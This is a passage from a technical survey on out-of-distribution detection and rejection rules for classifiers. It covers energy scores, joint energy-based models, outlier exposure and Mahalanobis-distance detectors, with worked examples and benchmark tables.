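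The advantage of two scores was small on real images. Franc and colleagues combined the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which stands in for r(x), with existing OOD scores, including KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training examples in feature space. On CIFAR-10, with at least 80% of ID images accepted, the selective risk was 0.676% for MSP, 0.665% for KNN and 0.652% for the combination. With about 8,000 accepted images, the combination made about two fewer errors than MSP and one fewer than KNN.

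The comparison also favoured the combination, because the procedure chose its weight μ on the same sample that it used to report the risk. Since μ could be zero, which gives MSP alone, the combination could never have a higher selective risk than MSP. The paper states that the double scores were better in all metrics, but its results include exceptions. With MNIST as ID data and Fashion-MNIST as OOD data, the single-score method ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985, against 0.962 and 0.976 for the two combinations.

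### Putting existing scores into the rule

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form for a user who limits the total share of rejected test inputs. They also show why the maximum posterior can fail badly in open set recognition.

A classifier trained only on the known classes divides all the probability among them. Suppose a photographed animal is a cat with probability 0.09, a dog with probability 0.01 and a member of an unknown class with probability 0.90. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs should report 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 for "cat". If the probabilities for another photograph are 0.6 for cat, 0.4 for dog and zero for the unknown class, it should report 0.6 for "cat". A threshold on the maximum posterior would therefore refuse the second photograph before the first,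 although the first has a 0.90 probability of showing an unknown animal.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for some distributions, no threshold on the maximum posterior reproduces the optimal rule. For example, if the known classes are equally probable at every input, the classifier's output is always the same, while the probability of the unknown class may vary from 0 to 1.

Their first method needs only ID data for training. It replaces the true posterior and likelihood ratio in the optimal rule with an existing confidence score and an existing OOD score. They prove that the method's expected loss is close to that of the optimal rule if both scores are accurate estimates. The proof supports the method only if the OOD score approximates a likelihood ratio, and most such scores were not designed to do so.

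A rule with the optimal form can perform worse than a simple baseline when one of its inputs is a poor estimate. The researchers measured the average combined cost of ID errors and accepted OOD inputs as the share of rejected inputs varied. In the ImageNet experiments, they first used a "residual" score, which measures how far an image's features depart from the directions in which ID features mostly vary. With this score, the method had the lowest cost on five of eight OOD datasets and a higher cost than MSP on the other three. On CelebA, a collection of faces, its cost was 0.145, compared with 0.241 for MSP. With a different OOD score, based on the size of the feature vector, the method was worse than MSP on all eight datasets.

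### Learning the ratio from unlabelled data

A system in use receives both ID and OOD inputs, and this unlabelled stream can help to estimate the likelihood ratio. Suppose a fraction a of the stream is ID. If one trains a second classifier to distinguish the stream from the ID training data, its output gives an estimate of the ratio of their densities:

p_stream(x)/p_I(x) = a + (1 − a) · p_O(x)/p_I(x).

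Subtracting a and dividing by 1 − a gives the likelihood ratio used in the optimal rule. To find a, Narasimhan and colleagues average the estimated ratio over inputs that are certainly ID, where p_O(x) is zero and the ratio equals a.

They tested this method on CIFAR-100. When the unlabelled stream contained the same kind of OOD images as the test, it had the lowest cost on five of seven OOD datasets, even though only 10% of the stream was OOD. Methods that used only ID data often did better when the OOD images in the stream and the test came from different datasets, probably because the learned ratio then described the wrong OOD distribution.

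Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, estimate a differently, as an extra parameter of the second classifier. They also give a formula for the weight μ that does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, which is usually unknown and may change over time. The user accepts at least a share t of ID inputs and minimises (1 − α) times the selective risk plus α times the share of OOD inputs accepted. The optimal weight is then

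μ = αt/(1 − α).

For example, if α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, then μ is 0.9. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, because the threshold only has to accept the required share of ID inputs.

The table gives some of their results with ImageNet as ID data. The values are percentages that summarise the combined risk over all values of t, and lower is better. SSB-hard contains classes that are not in ImageNet-1K but closely resemble those that are.

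| Score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
| Learned likelihood ratio | 14.25 | 12.70 | 13.19 |
| MSP plus the best existing OOD score | 17.40 | 6.76 | 6.95 |
| MSP plus the learned likelihood ratio | 6.37 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

On SSB-hard, adding an existing OOD score to MSP makes almost no difference, while adding the learned ratio reduces the risk by nearly two thirds. The quality of the ratio therefore matters much more than the decision to add two scores. But the comparison favours the learned ratio, because half of the unlabelled data were OOD images from the same dataset as the test images, which the existing scores did not use. The results show how well a system can do when it has already received many OOD inputs of the kind it needs to refuse, not how it would handle a new kind.

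The method also requires that the OOD distribution is not a mixture containing the ID distribution. Otherwise, one could not tell how much of the unlabelled stream comes from each distribution.

### Comparing the data with an idealised distribution

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, use a density ratio that needs no OOD distribution. They start with a trained classifier and look for an idealised input distribution Q on which it would perform well. Q must have a low expected loss but also stay close to the true distribution P. If one measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the solution is

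Q(x)/P(x) = exp(−r(x)/λ)/Z,

where λ controls how closely Q must follow P and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The system refuses inputs for which this ratio is small, because they are rarer in the idealised distribution than in the real one.

This ratio falls whenever r(x) rises, so a threshold on it is equivalent to a threshold on the expected loss. Soen and colleagues prove that the method recovers Chow's rule when the classifier is optimal. Like Chow's rule, the method cannot recognise outliers. In the two-class example with a loss of 1 per error and λ = 1, exp(−r(x)) is about 1 at both x = 0 and x = 10, but 0.61 at x = 2. The method compares two densities, but Q is P reweighted, so the density of P at x cancels in the ratio.

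They tested the method on gas sensor data, records of human movement and MNIST, both with correct training labels and with 25% of the labels changed at random. It matched or outperformed four other rejection methods in most tests, especially when the system refused fewer than 5% of inputs. On the noisy version of MNIST, some methods that trained the classifier and the rejector together did better. The new method estimates r(x) from the classifier's probabilities, so the researchers first calibrated these, adjusting them to match the observed class frequencies.

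*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025), a theoretical follow-up, extends the idealised distribution to inputs and labels together. The solution reduces the probability of each pair (x,y) according to the classifier's loss on that pair. Because the true label is unknown at test time, the method then sums over the labels. The resulting ratio is proportional to the average of exp(−loss/λ) over the possible labels, whereas the earlier method uses exp(−average loss/λ).

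If every error has a loss of 1, both versions give lower scores as the probability of error increases, so they rank inputs in the same order. They can differ when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Suppose class 1 is correct for one input with probability 0.9, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.999999. In the other 10% of cases the loss is 13.8, so the average loss is 1.38. For a second input, the classifier gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, so the loss is always 0.69. Chow's rule with this loss would refuse the first input before the second. With λ = 1, the joint version gives the first input a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0.5, so it would refuse them in the opposite order.

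The joint version reduces the effect of rare but very large losses. Soen proves that, with suitably matched thresholds, it accepts every input that Chow's rule accepts. For a modified logarithmic loss, it is equivalent to a threshold on a skewed Bhattacharyya divergence between the true and estimated class probabilities, while Chow's rule gives a threshold on the KL divergence. The true probabilities are unknown in practice, and the paper contains no experiments. The density of x cancels again, so the joint version has the same limitation with outliers as the earlier method, even though it uses the joint distribution.

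### What a system can learn from normal data alone

The main obstacle to using the optimal rule is that p_O is usually unknown. A detector trained only on ID data can still work, but it implicitly assumes something about where foreign inputs lie. Plain density scoring, for instance, assumes a uniform p_O, as do energy scores to the extent that they estimate p_I(x) from a classifier's logits.

Fang and colleagues examine which assumptions are sufficient to make OOD detection learnable. They call it learnable for a set of paired ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm, given more and more labelled ID examples, approaches the lowest risk that its class of models can achieve on every pair in the set.

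Overlap between the distributions makes this difficult. In the synthetic problem with three classes, both ID and OOD inputs occur near 3. The system should accept most inputs there if OOD inputs are rare and refuse them if OOD inputs are common. The ID training data are the same in both cases, so the system cannot learn from them which to do. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. As the proportion of OOD inputs varies, the lowest achievable risk must equal the weighted average of the lowest risks on ID and OOD data separately. This means that one model must come arbitrarily close to the best result on both kinds of data at once.

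For neural networks and a single normal class, they prove that any overlap makes OOD detection unlearnable when the proportion of OOD inputs is unknown. Their proof requires that a model can achieve zero risk on the ID data by accepting everything. With several overlapping classes, even the best classifier makes some errors, so the proof doesn't apply. They conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases.

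OOD detection may not be learnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Fully connected networks of a suitable size can learn it for all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically satisfy this condition, but the number of possible images is enormous, and the theorem shows only that some sufficiently large network exists. With one normal class and a finite number of inputs, the model must be able to represent almost every possible division of the inputs into ID and OOD.

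The results are more favourable for far OOD data. A nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best result as the training set grows if every OOD input is at least some fixed distance from every possible ID input, the input space is closed and bounded, and the ID classes are learnable. Near OOD data may overlap with ID data, and Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when detection is feasible in that case.

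Franc, Paplham and Prusa extend the impossibility result to the task of refusing both OOD inputs and inputs likely to be misclassified. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm that uses only ID data can guarantee a result close to that of the optimal rule, unless there is only one rejector to choose from. Their own method therefore uses unlabelled data from the system's operation.

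## Reading a joint density from a classifier's logits

The optimal rule for refusing inputs needs densities, but an ordinary neural classifier computes only one logit per class. *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) showed how to interpret these logits as an unnormalised joint density of inputs and labels. Several widely used detectors rely on this interpretation, although ordinary training does not make it accurate.

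### Logits as log densities

One can write any positive density in the form

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z.

The function E, called the energy, is low where data are common. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and it makes the total probability 1. An energy-based model uses a neural network for E. The network can be almost any function, but nobody can compute Z for images because the integral runs over every possible image.

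Grathwohl and colleagues apply the same form to pairs, with the negative logit −ℓᵧ as the energy of an input and its label y:

p(x,y) = exp(ℓᵧ) / Z.

Summing over the classes gives the input marginal:

p(x) = Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) / Z.

The logarithm of p(x) is LSE(x) − log Z, where LSE(x) = log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ) is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the softmax, exp(ℓᵧ) / Σₖ exp(ℓₖ). The classifier's predictions therefore stay the same, and the logits now also define a density over inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues call the result a joint energy-based model (JEM).

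Three common scores correspond to different parts of this model. In each case, a high value means that the input looks normal.

| Score | Formula | Meaning in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | largest softmax output | posterior of the predicted label |
| Maximum logit | max ℓₖ | log joint density at the predicted label, plus log Z |
| Energy score | LSE(x) | log marginal density, plus log Z |

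Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a replacement for MSP that needs no retraining. The maximum logit, the energy score LSE(x) and MSP are related by log MSP = max ℓₖ − LSE(x). For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the maximum logit is 5, the energy score is about 5.07 and log MSP is about −0.07.

The energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, the same limit as before on how much a model's own best label can add. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the maximum logit's share of the energy score grows and approaches 1 as the features are scaled up. The joint and marginal scores are therefore almost the same for confident predictions.

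### The free shift in the logits

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities and the classification loss unchanged, but lowers the energy by that number. For example, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5) both give the first class a probability of 0.9995. Their energies are about −10 and −4, so under the joint model, the first input has about 400 times the density of the second.

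The shift can also vary from input to input. For any classifier and any positive density q(x), adding log q(x) − LSE(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged and makes q the model's marginal density. All these networks have the same classification loss, so minimising it cannot single out the one with the right density.

The earlier example of two equally likely classes, distributed as N(0,1) and N(4,1), shows how wrong the result can be. The logits 4 − 2x for class 1 and 2x − 4 for class 2 give the exact posterior at every input.

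| Input | True log p(x) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1.61 | 0.9997 | 4 | 4.00 |
| x = 2 | −2.92 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| x = 10 | −19.61 | 1.0000 | 16 | 16.00 |

All three scores rank the outlier at x = 10 as the most normal input. To match the true density, both logits would need the extra term −x²/2 + 2x − 5.61. This term makes the density decrease far from the data, but it is the same for both classes, so a classifier doesn't need it to predict the label.

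### Why the energy score often works anyway

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of ID inputs. For a training example of class y, the gradient of the loss pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. Changing the logits directly in this way would raise LSE, and so lower the energy, whenever the correct class was already the most probable. This supports their argument for training examples, but the loss has no term that raises the energy of other inputs.

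In practice, training restricts the free shift because its upward and downward pushes on the logits cancel when added over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore does not change the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, pulls this sum towards zero. Once the weights and biases each sum to zero over the classes, the logits of every input do too. Such a network could produce neither (10, 2, 1) nor (4, −4, −5).

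In that case, the energy score depends only on the posterior:

LSE(x) = −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x).

When each input's logits sum to zero and there are only two classes, the energy score ranks inputs exactly as MSP does. With more classes the rankings can differ, because MSP falls sharply if one rival class is close, while the energy score averages over all classes. Suppose an ambiguous photograph of a pet has logits of 9 for both cat and dog and −2.25 for each of eight other classes, while a foreign image has one logit of 3 and nine of −0.33. MSP is 0.50 for the pet and 0.76 for the foreign image, so it ranks the foreign image as more normal. The energy scores are 9.7 and 3.3, so they rank the pet as more normal, which is the right order for detecting foreign inputs. MSP is more useful for avoiding misclassifications, because the pet is the riskier input to accept.

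Only experiments can show whether foreign images have low energy scores. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that their logits often have a lower maximum and higher values for the other classes. One plausible reason is that these images lack the features that raise a particular class's logit, such as the wheels of a car.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six OOD datasets. The energy score reduced the average FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two datasets, textures and the house-number photographs of SVHN.

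Results also depend on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared the three scores on several image classifiers and found that their ranking on ResNet-50d was reversed on MobileNetV3 and different again on a Swin Transformer. Its method therefore selects how many of the largest logits to use for each network.

### Scores that correct for shifts

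*Revisiting Logit Distributions* also proposes LogitGap, the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change this score, which is 8.5 for both (10, 2, 1) and (4, −4, −5). LogitGap is proportional to the maximum logit minus the average logit, so if each input's logits sum to zero, it ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does. The paper proves that LogitGap outperforms a maximum softmax score if the softmax first divides the logits by a temperature above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 100 classes, the temperature must exceed 198, so the theorem does not cover the ordinary softmax, which has a temperature of 1.

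Some classes have systematically larger logits than others, so an image can have a high energy score because of its predicted class. *TriScore* (2026) addresses this by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. This removes a fixed offset for each class, but not a shift that varies between inputs.

In graphs, such as networks of linked documents, some detectors average the energies of neighbouring nodes, so an unusual shift that makes one node's energy extreme can also distort the scores of the nodes around it. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) therefore adds penalties during training. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) explains that these penalties limit how much the size and sum of the logits vary between nodes.

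Multi-label data need a different energy because one image can have several labels, such as "dog" and "car". The network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label k, with probability pₖ that the label applies. The logit for "yes" is ℓₖ and the logit for "no" is fixed at zero, so the label's energy score is log(1 + exp(ℓₖ)). JointEnergy adds these scores over all labels, so several well-supported labels together count as stronger evidence that an image is normal. For graphs, the survey describes ML-GOOD, which combines the average and the maximum of the label-wise energies.

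Fixing the "no" logit removes the free shift but does not provide a density over inputs. The energy score for one label equals −log(1 − pₖ), so JointEnergy depends only on the predicted label probabilities.

### Training the logits as a density

JEM uses the free shift to learn p(x). Its training maximises

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

The first term is the usual classification objective. The gradient of the second term with respect to the network's weights is

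∇LSE(x) − average of ∇LSE(x′),

where x′ is a sample from the model itself. Each step therefore raises the energy score of a real image and lowers that of generated images. If the model gives too much density to some region, samples appear there and training reduces it.

JEM generates samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It starts from noise or an earlier sample, then repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises LSE, adding a little noise each time. Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 such steps per training update, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary update. To save time, they kept a buffer of 10,000 earlier samples and started only 5% of the chains from noise.

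JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same type. Much of this difference came from removing batch normalisation, which makes a network's output depend on the other images in its batch. Removing it from the standard network lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%.

The table gives AUROC values in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10. The gradient score is the negative norm of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels. It penalises images at a narrow peak, where the density may be high but the surrounding region contains little probability.

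| Model and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, MSP | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| JEM, MSP | 89 | 87 | 79 |
| JEM, log p(x) | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, gradient score | 83 | 82 | 79 |

JEM's density scored 67% on SVHN, which was a large improvement for a density at the time. Glow, a generative model with a normalised density, scored 5%. But JEM's density performed worse than its posterior on all three datasets. The density was clearly better on uniform noise, with an AUROC of 100% against 41% for MSP.

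The learned density also varied with class and background. The 100 JEM-generated images with the highest p(x) were all cars. Within a class, the most probable images had a centred object on a white background.

The models regularly diverged during training. Grathwohl and colleagues traced this to occasional samples in the buffer with unusually high energy, which produced enormous gradients. Limiting the gradients or discarding these samples either failed to solve the problem or harmed performance. Lower learning rates and more sampling steps helped, but slowed training.

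In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, Knopov (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The best accuracy in the main comparison was 92.88%, almost exactly the original figure, but all four training runs diverged between epochs 115 and 132. Two runs used the original sampler and two used an alternative, which gave no detectable advantage.

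The density was also less reliable than the original result suggested. With the original sampler, the AUROC on SVHN at the selected checkpoints was 57% in one run and 61% in the other, compared with 67% in the original result. Earlier in training it had been as low as 42% and 34%, so the models tended to rank house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images. Their classification accuracy at those points was about 90%, so good accuracy is weak evidence of a good density.

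In the master's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) trained models on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, another ranking measure on which higher is better. For inputs very far from the training data, JEM's density scored 95% and a standard classifier's MSP scored 34%. On handwritten Japanese characters, however, JEM scored 49% and MSP 98%.

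Elflein also found that a large weight on the classification term made the learned density increase with distance from the data. In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the logits eventually change linearly along any straight line away from the data. If a logit rises without limit, the density can too, and Z becomes infinite. Elflein proved that, under a mild condition, making all weights in the last layer negative makes the density approach zero far from the data. In experiments with one training method, this change greatly improved detection of noise and other unnatural inputs.

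Recent research on JEMs has concentrated on other uses. In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause errors. They searched for changes that raised an image's energy, then trained the network to lower it again. On CIFAR-10, their model classified 66% of images correctly under a standard attack, compared with 7% for the original JEM and 0.06% for an ordinary classifier. These figures measure robustness and do not show whether the energy detects foreign images.

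Sampling remains an obstacle. Knopov describes DAT, which replaces JEM's random sampler with a deterministic one and produces much more realistic images. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) avoids full JEM training because it is reportedly unstable. Instead, it keeps the classifier fixed and passes the classifier's energy gradients to a second network that learns to generate speech. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that JEM's abilities on tabular data are still unknown, since researchers have tested such models almost exclusively on images. Elflein's thesis is an exception, as it includes two tabular datasets.

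### Training on auxiliary outliers

Another way to control the shift is to train the network on examples of foreign inputs. These auxiliary outliers are usually a large, varied collection of unlabelled images, which ideally prepares the detector for kinds of images that the collection does not contain.

Liu and colleagues fine-tune a classifier with two target energies, such as −23 for ID images and −5 for outliers. The loss adds a squared penalty when an ID image's energy is above the first target or an outlier's is below the second. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 3.3%. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on outliers, reached 8.5%.

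Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what such detectors estimate if training succeeds perfectly. Let d(x) be the probability that an input is ID rather than an auxiliary outlier. Between the two targets, the expected energy penalty at x is proportional to

d(x)(E + 23)² + (1 − d(x))(E + 5)².

The minimum is at E = −23d(x) − 5(1 − d(x)), a weighted average of the targets. This is compatible with optimal classification, because shifting all logits equally can produce the desired energy without changing the posterior.

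At its optimum, the energy score therefore ranks inputs in the same order as a binary classifier trained to separate ID images from the auxiliary outliers. If ID images and outliers are equally common in training, the classifier's probability that x is ID is d(x) = p_I(x)/(p_I(x) + p_O(x)), which rises with the ratio of the two densities. The score estimates the likelihood ratio in the optimal refusal rule, with the auxiliary outliers in place of the unknown foreign inputs.

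As noted earlier, scoring by density alone implicitly assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to separate ID images from uniform noise. It detected the noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of OOD images was only 46%.

Class labels can also enter the score. A network with an additional background class for outliers estimates both d(x) and the posterior of the known classes, so one can use the product d(x) p_I(ŷ|x). Accepting inputs for which this product is at least t is equivalent to requiring

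p_I(x,ŷ) ≥ t p_I(x) + t p_O(x).

This is the optimal rule from the previous section, with a loss of 1 − t for refusing and c = t. At its optimum, Outlier Exposure combines the same two quantities differently, giving a largest softmax probability of d(x) p_I(ŷ|x) + (1 − d(x))/K.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for CIFAR-10, with images from the OpenImages collection as auxiliary outliers. The mean covers seven OOD datasets.

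| Method | Mean | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, MSP | 53.0 | 60.4 | 47.9 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 65.6 | 10.4 |
| Background class, d(x) only | 18.8 | 72.0 | 2.4 |
| Background class, d(x) times posterior | 16.5 | 55.2 | 7.5 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 9.6 |

Including the posterior helped on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 but increased the errors on SVHN. d(x) alone had the lower mean when CIFAR-100 was the training data. Outlier Exposure and both background-class scores were within half a percentage point of each other when averaged over five combinations of training and outlier data.

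Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which the choice of score matters more. Suppose a classifier identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, and half of the photographs show the side that is identical in all K countries. For that side, d(x) is 1 and every country has a posterior of 1/K. For a poker chip used as an outlier, d(x) is 0. Outlier Exposure gives both a score of 1/K, so it cannot separate them. The product of d(x) and the posterior is 1/K for the coin and 0 for the chip.

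All these methods depend on the outliers used in training. Earlier experiments mostly used 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both came from that collection. Energy fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 30% on CIFAR-100 images when the outliers came from Tiny Images, compared with 66% when they came from OpenImages. The two experiments also differed in some training details, but a standard classifier trained without outliers performed similarly in both, at 63% and 60%.

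Even after fine-tuning on outliers, the energy score can fail on inputs far from the training images. In Elflein's tests on Fashion-MNIST, the density implied by the fine-tuned network kept increasing as inputs moved away from the data. On the most distant inputs, its precision-recall score was 30.7%, the value a completely reversed ranking would give when normal and foreign inputs are equally common.

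## Modelling each class in feature space

Ordinary training does not turn a classifier's logits into a reliable density over inputs, but one can instead fit a density to the trained network's features, z. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) fits one Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. This detector works with any trained classifier and became a standard method, but later experiments cast doubt on how much of its success comes from the class labels.

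### Distance to the nearest class

The basic method is short:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its features.
2. Average the features of each class k to get its mean, μₖ. Then compute one covariance matrix for all classes, S = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ(yᵢ))(zᵢ − μ(yᵢ))ᵀ, where μ(yᵢ) is the mean of example i's own class.
3. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class, dₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ). The smallest of these distances is the anomaly score.

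In one dimension, dₖ is the squared number of standard deviations between z and the class mean. In several dimensions, S⁻¹ measures each direction in units of its own standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in one direction and 10 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 100 to the squared distance in the first direction and 0.01 in the second.

The score follows from the formula for a Gaussian density:

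log p(z|k) = −½ dₖ(z) − ½ log det(2πS).

The last term is the same for every class because the classes share S. If they are also equally frequent, the nearest class is the one with the highest joint density p(z,y). Half the smallest distance therefore equals −log max p(z,y), apart from a constant, and by the earlier limit −log max p(z,y) is within log K of −log p(z).

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) makes the stronger claim, as a theorem, that the smallest distance ranks inputs exactly as p(z) does. With several classes this is only approximately true. For example, a point midway between two class means has the same smallest distance as a point equally far from one of them on the side facing away from the other. But the midpoint has about twice the density, because both classes contribute density there.

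### Why Gaussian classes give a linear softmax

Multiplying out the distance gives

dₖ(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀS⁻¹z + μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ.

The first term does not depend on the class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the class densities into a posterior. What remains is a softmax with the logits

ℓₖ = μₖᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log p(y = k).

These are linear in z, with weights S⁻¹μₖ and a constant for each class, the same form as a neural classifier's last layer. Lee and colleagues took this as a reason to expect Gaussian features in a trained network. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance do imply a linear softmax, but so do many other distributions, so a linear last layer doesn't show that the features are Gaussian.

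As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the nearest mean and matched the softmax accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the distances compare classes correctly, but not that they measure rarity correctly, because rarity depends on the term that cancelled.

That term, −½zᵀS⁻¹z, is part of the shared shift that a classifier can ignore. For the two classes N(0,1) and N(4,1), it equals −x²/2, which is missing from the logits 4 − 2x and 2x − 4. Those logits made x = 10 look like the most normal input, even though its squared distance to the nearest class mean is 36.

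With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers from SVHN as OOD images, the distance had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 89.9% and 67.5% for MSP.

### Combining several layers

Lee and colleagues improved these results with two additions. The first slightly changes every pixel of a test image to reduce the image's distance to the nearest class, then scores the altered image. This raised the AUROC on SVHN to 98.3%. ODIN, a similar earlier detector that alters images to raise their softmax score, reached 96.7%.

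The second addition fits class means and a shared covariance to the features at the end of every block of the network, not just the last. The final score is a weighted sum of the distances from each block. Earlier layers keep more detail about the input and often separated foreign images better than the final features. Combining layers raised the AUROC from 93.9% to 98.4%, and both additions together gave 99.1%.

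The weights came from a small classifier trained on 1,000 normal images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset used in the test. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the settings with adversarial images, which need no OOD data. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4% on SVHN and from 98.2% to 82.3% on the LSUN scene photographs. Much of the performance in the best results therefore came from tuning on images from the test OOD dataset.

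*COMBOOD* (2026) can summarise many layers more compactly by recording only the largest and smallest values in each activation layer, so a network with r such layers gives 2r numbers per image. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance between these numbers and their overall mean across the training set, without using classes.

### A foreign input between two classes

Whether it is safe to ignore the classes depends on where the foreign inputs lie. Suppose two equally frequent classes have means (−4, 0) and (4, 0), and within each class the two features are independent with variance 1. The first feature separates the classes, while the second has the same distribution in both.

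A single Gaussian fitted to all the data has its mean at (0, 0). Its variance is 17 for the first feature (1 within the classes plus 16 between them) and 1 for the second. The table gives squared distances.

| Point | To the nearest class | Under the single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), centre of a class | 0 | 0.94 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 16 | 0 |
| (4, 4), off to one side | 16 | 16.94 |

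Only about one in 3,000 members of a class is as far from the class mean as (0, 0). The single Gaussian still scores that point as the most normal one possible because it lies at the average of the two classes, so only a detector that models the classes can reject it.

However, the labels make almost no difference at (4, 4). The point is unusual in the second feature, which is distributed identically in both classes, so both detectors flag it. Class labels help only with foreign inputs that deviate in directions where the classes differ.

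### Removing the labels

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, suspected that the usual explanation for the method was wrong. A softmax classifier takes inner products between features and its weight vectors, which spreads each class outwards from the origin. Classes pointing in different directions should then have differently oriented covariances. The detector worked even though a shared covariance should fit such classes badly.

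They therefore fitted one Gaussian to all the features and ignored the labels. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as out-of-distribution data, the AUROC was 93.92% with either the class Gaussians or the single Gaussian.

To find out why, they split the distance along the principal components of the features, the uncorrelated directions in which the features vary. The squared distance is then

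d(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ²/λᵢ,

where aᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance there. Dividing by λᵢ gives great weight to small deviations in directions where normal data hardly vary.

The network had 512 features. With the class Gaussians, the nine directions of largest variance gave an AUROC of 88.1%, while the other 503 gave 94.1%. The pattern was reversed for classification. A simple classifier using the first nine components of the data from all classes together reached 94.1% accuracy, as high as with all 512. One using the other 503 reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

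Most of the detector's success on SVHN therefore came from directions that carry little class information. The house numbers deviated in those directions, much as (4, 4) does in the example. This fits an earlier result. Lee and colleagues found that their detector still performed well after they gave random labels to some of the CIFAR-10 training images.

Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the comparison on 18 pairs of datasets and networks, using several layers and altered inputs. When they tuned both versions on the OOD dataset used for testing, the results never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The differences were larger when they tested on a different OOD dataset from the one used for tuning, but neither version was consistently better. On LSUN, class Gaussians scored 98.4% against the other version's 93.0% with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, but 43.4% against 76.7% with a ResNet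 trained on CIFAR-100.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested a pair not included above, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images look alike but show different things. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the class-blind Gaussian had an AUROC of 52.9%, barely better than guessing, while class Gaussians reached 74.9%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the figures were 83.8% and 88.5%.

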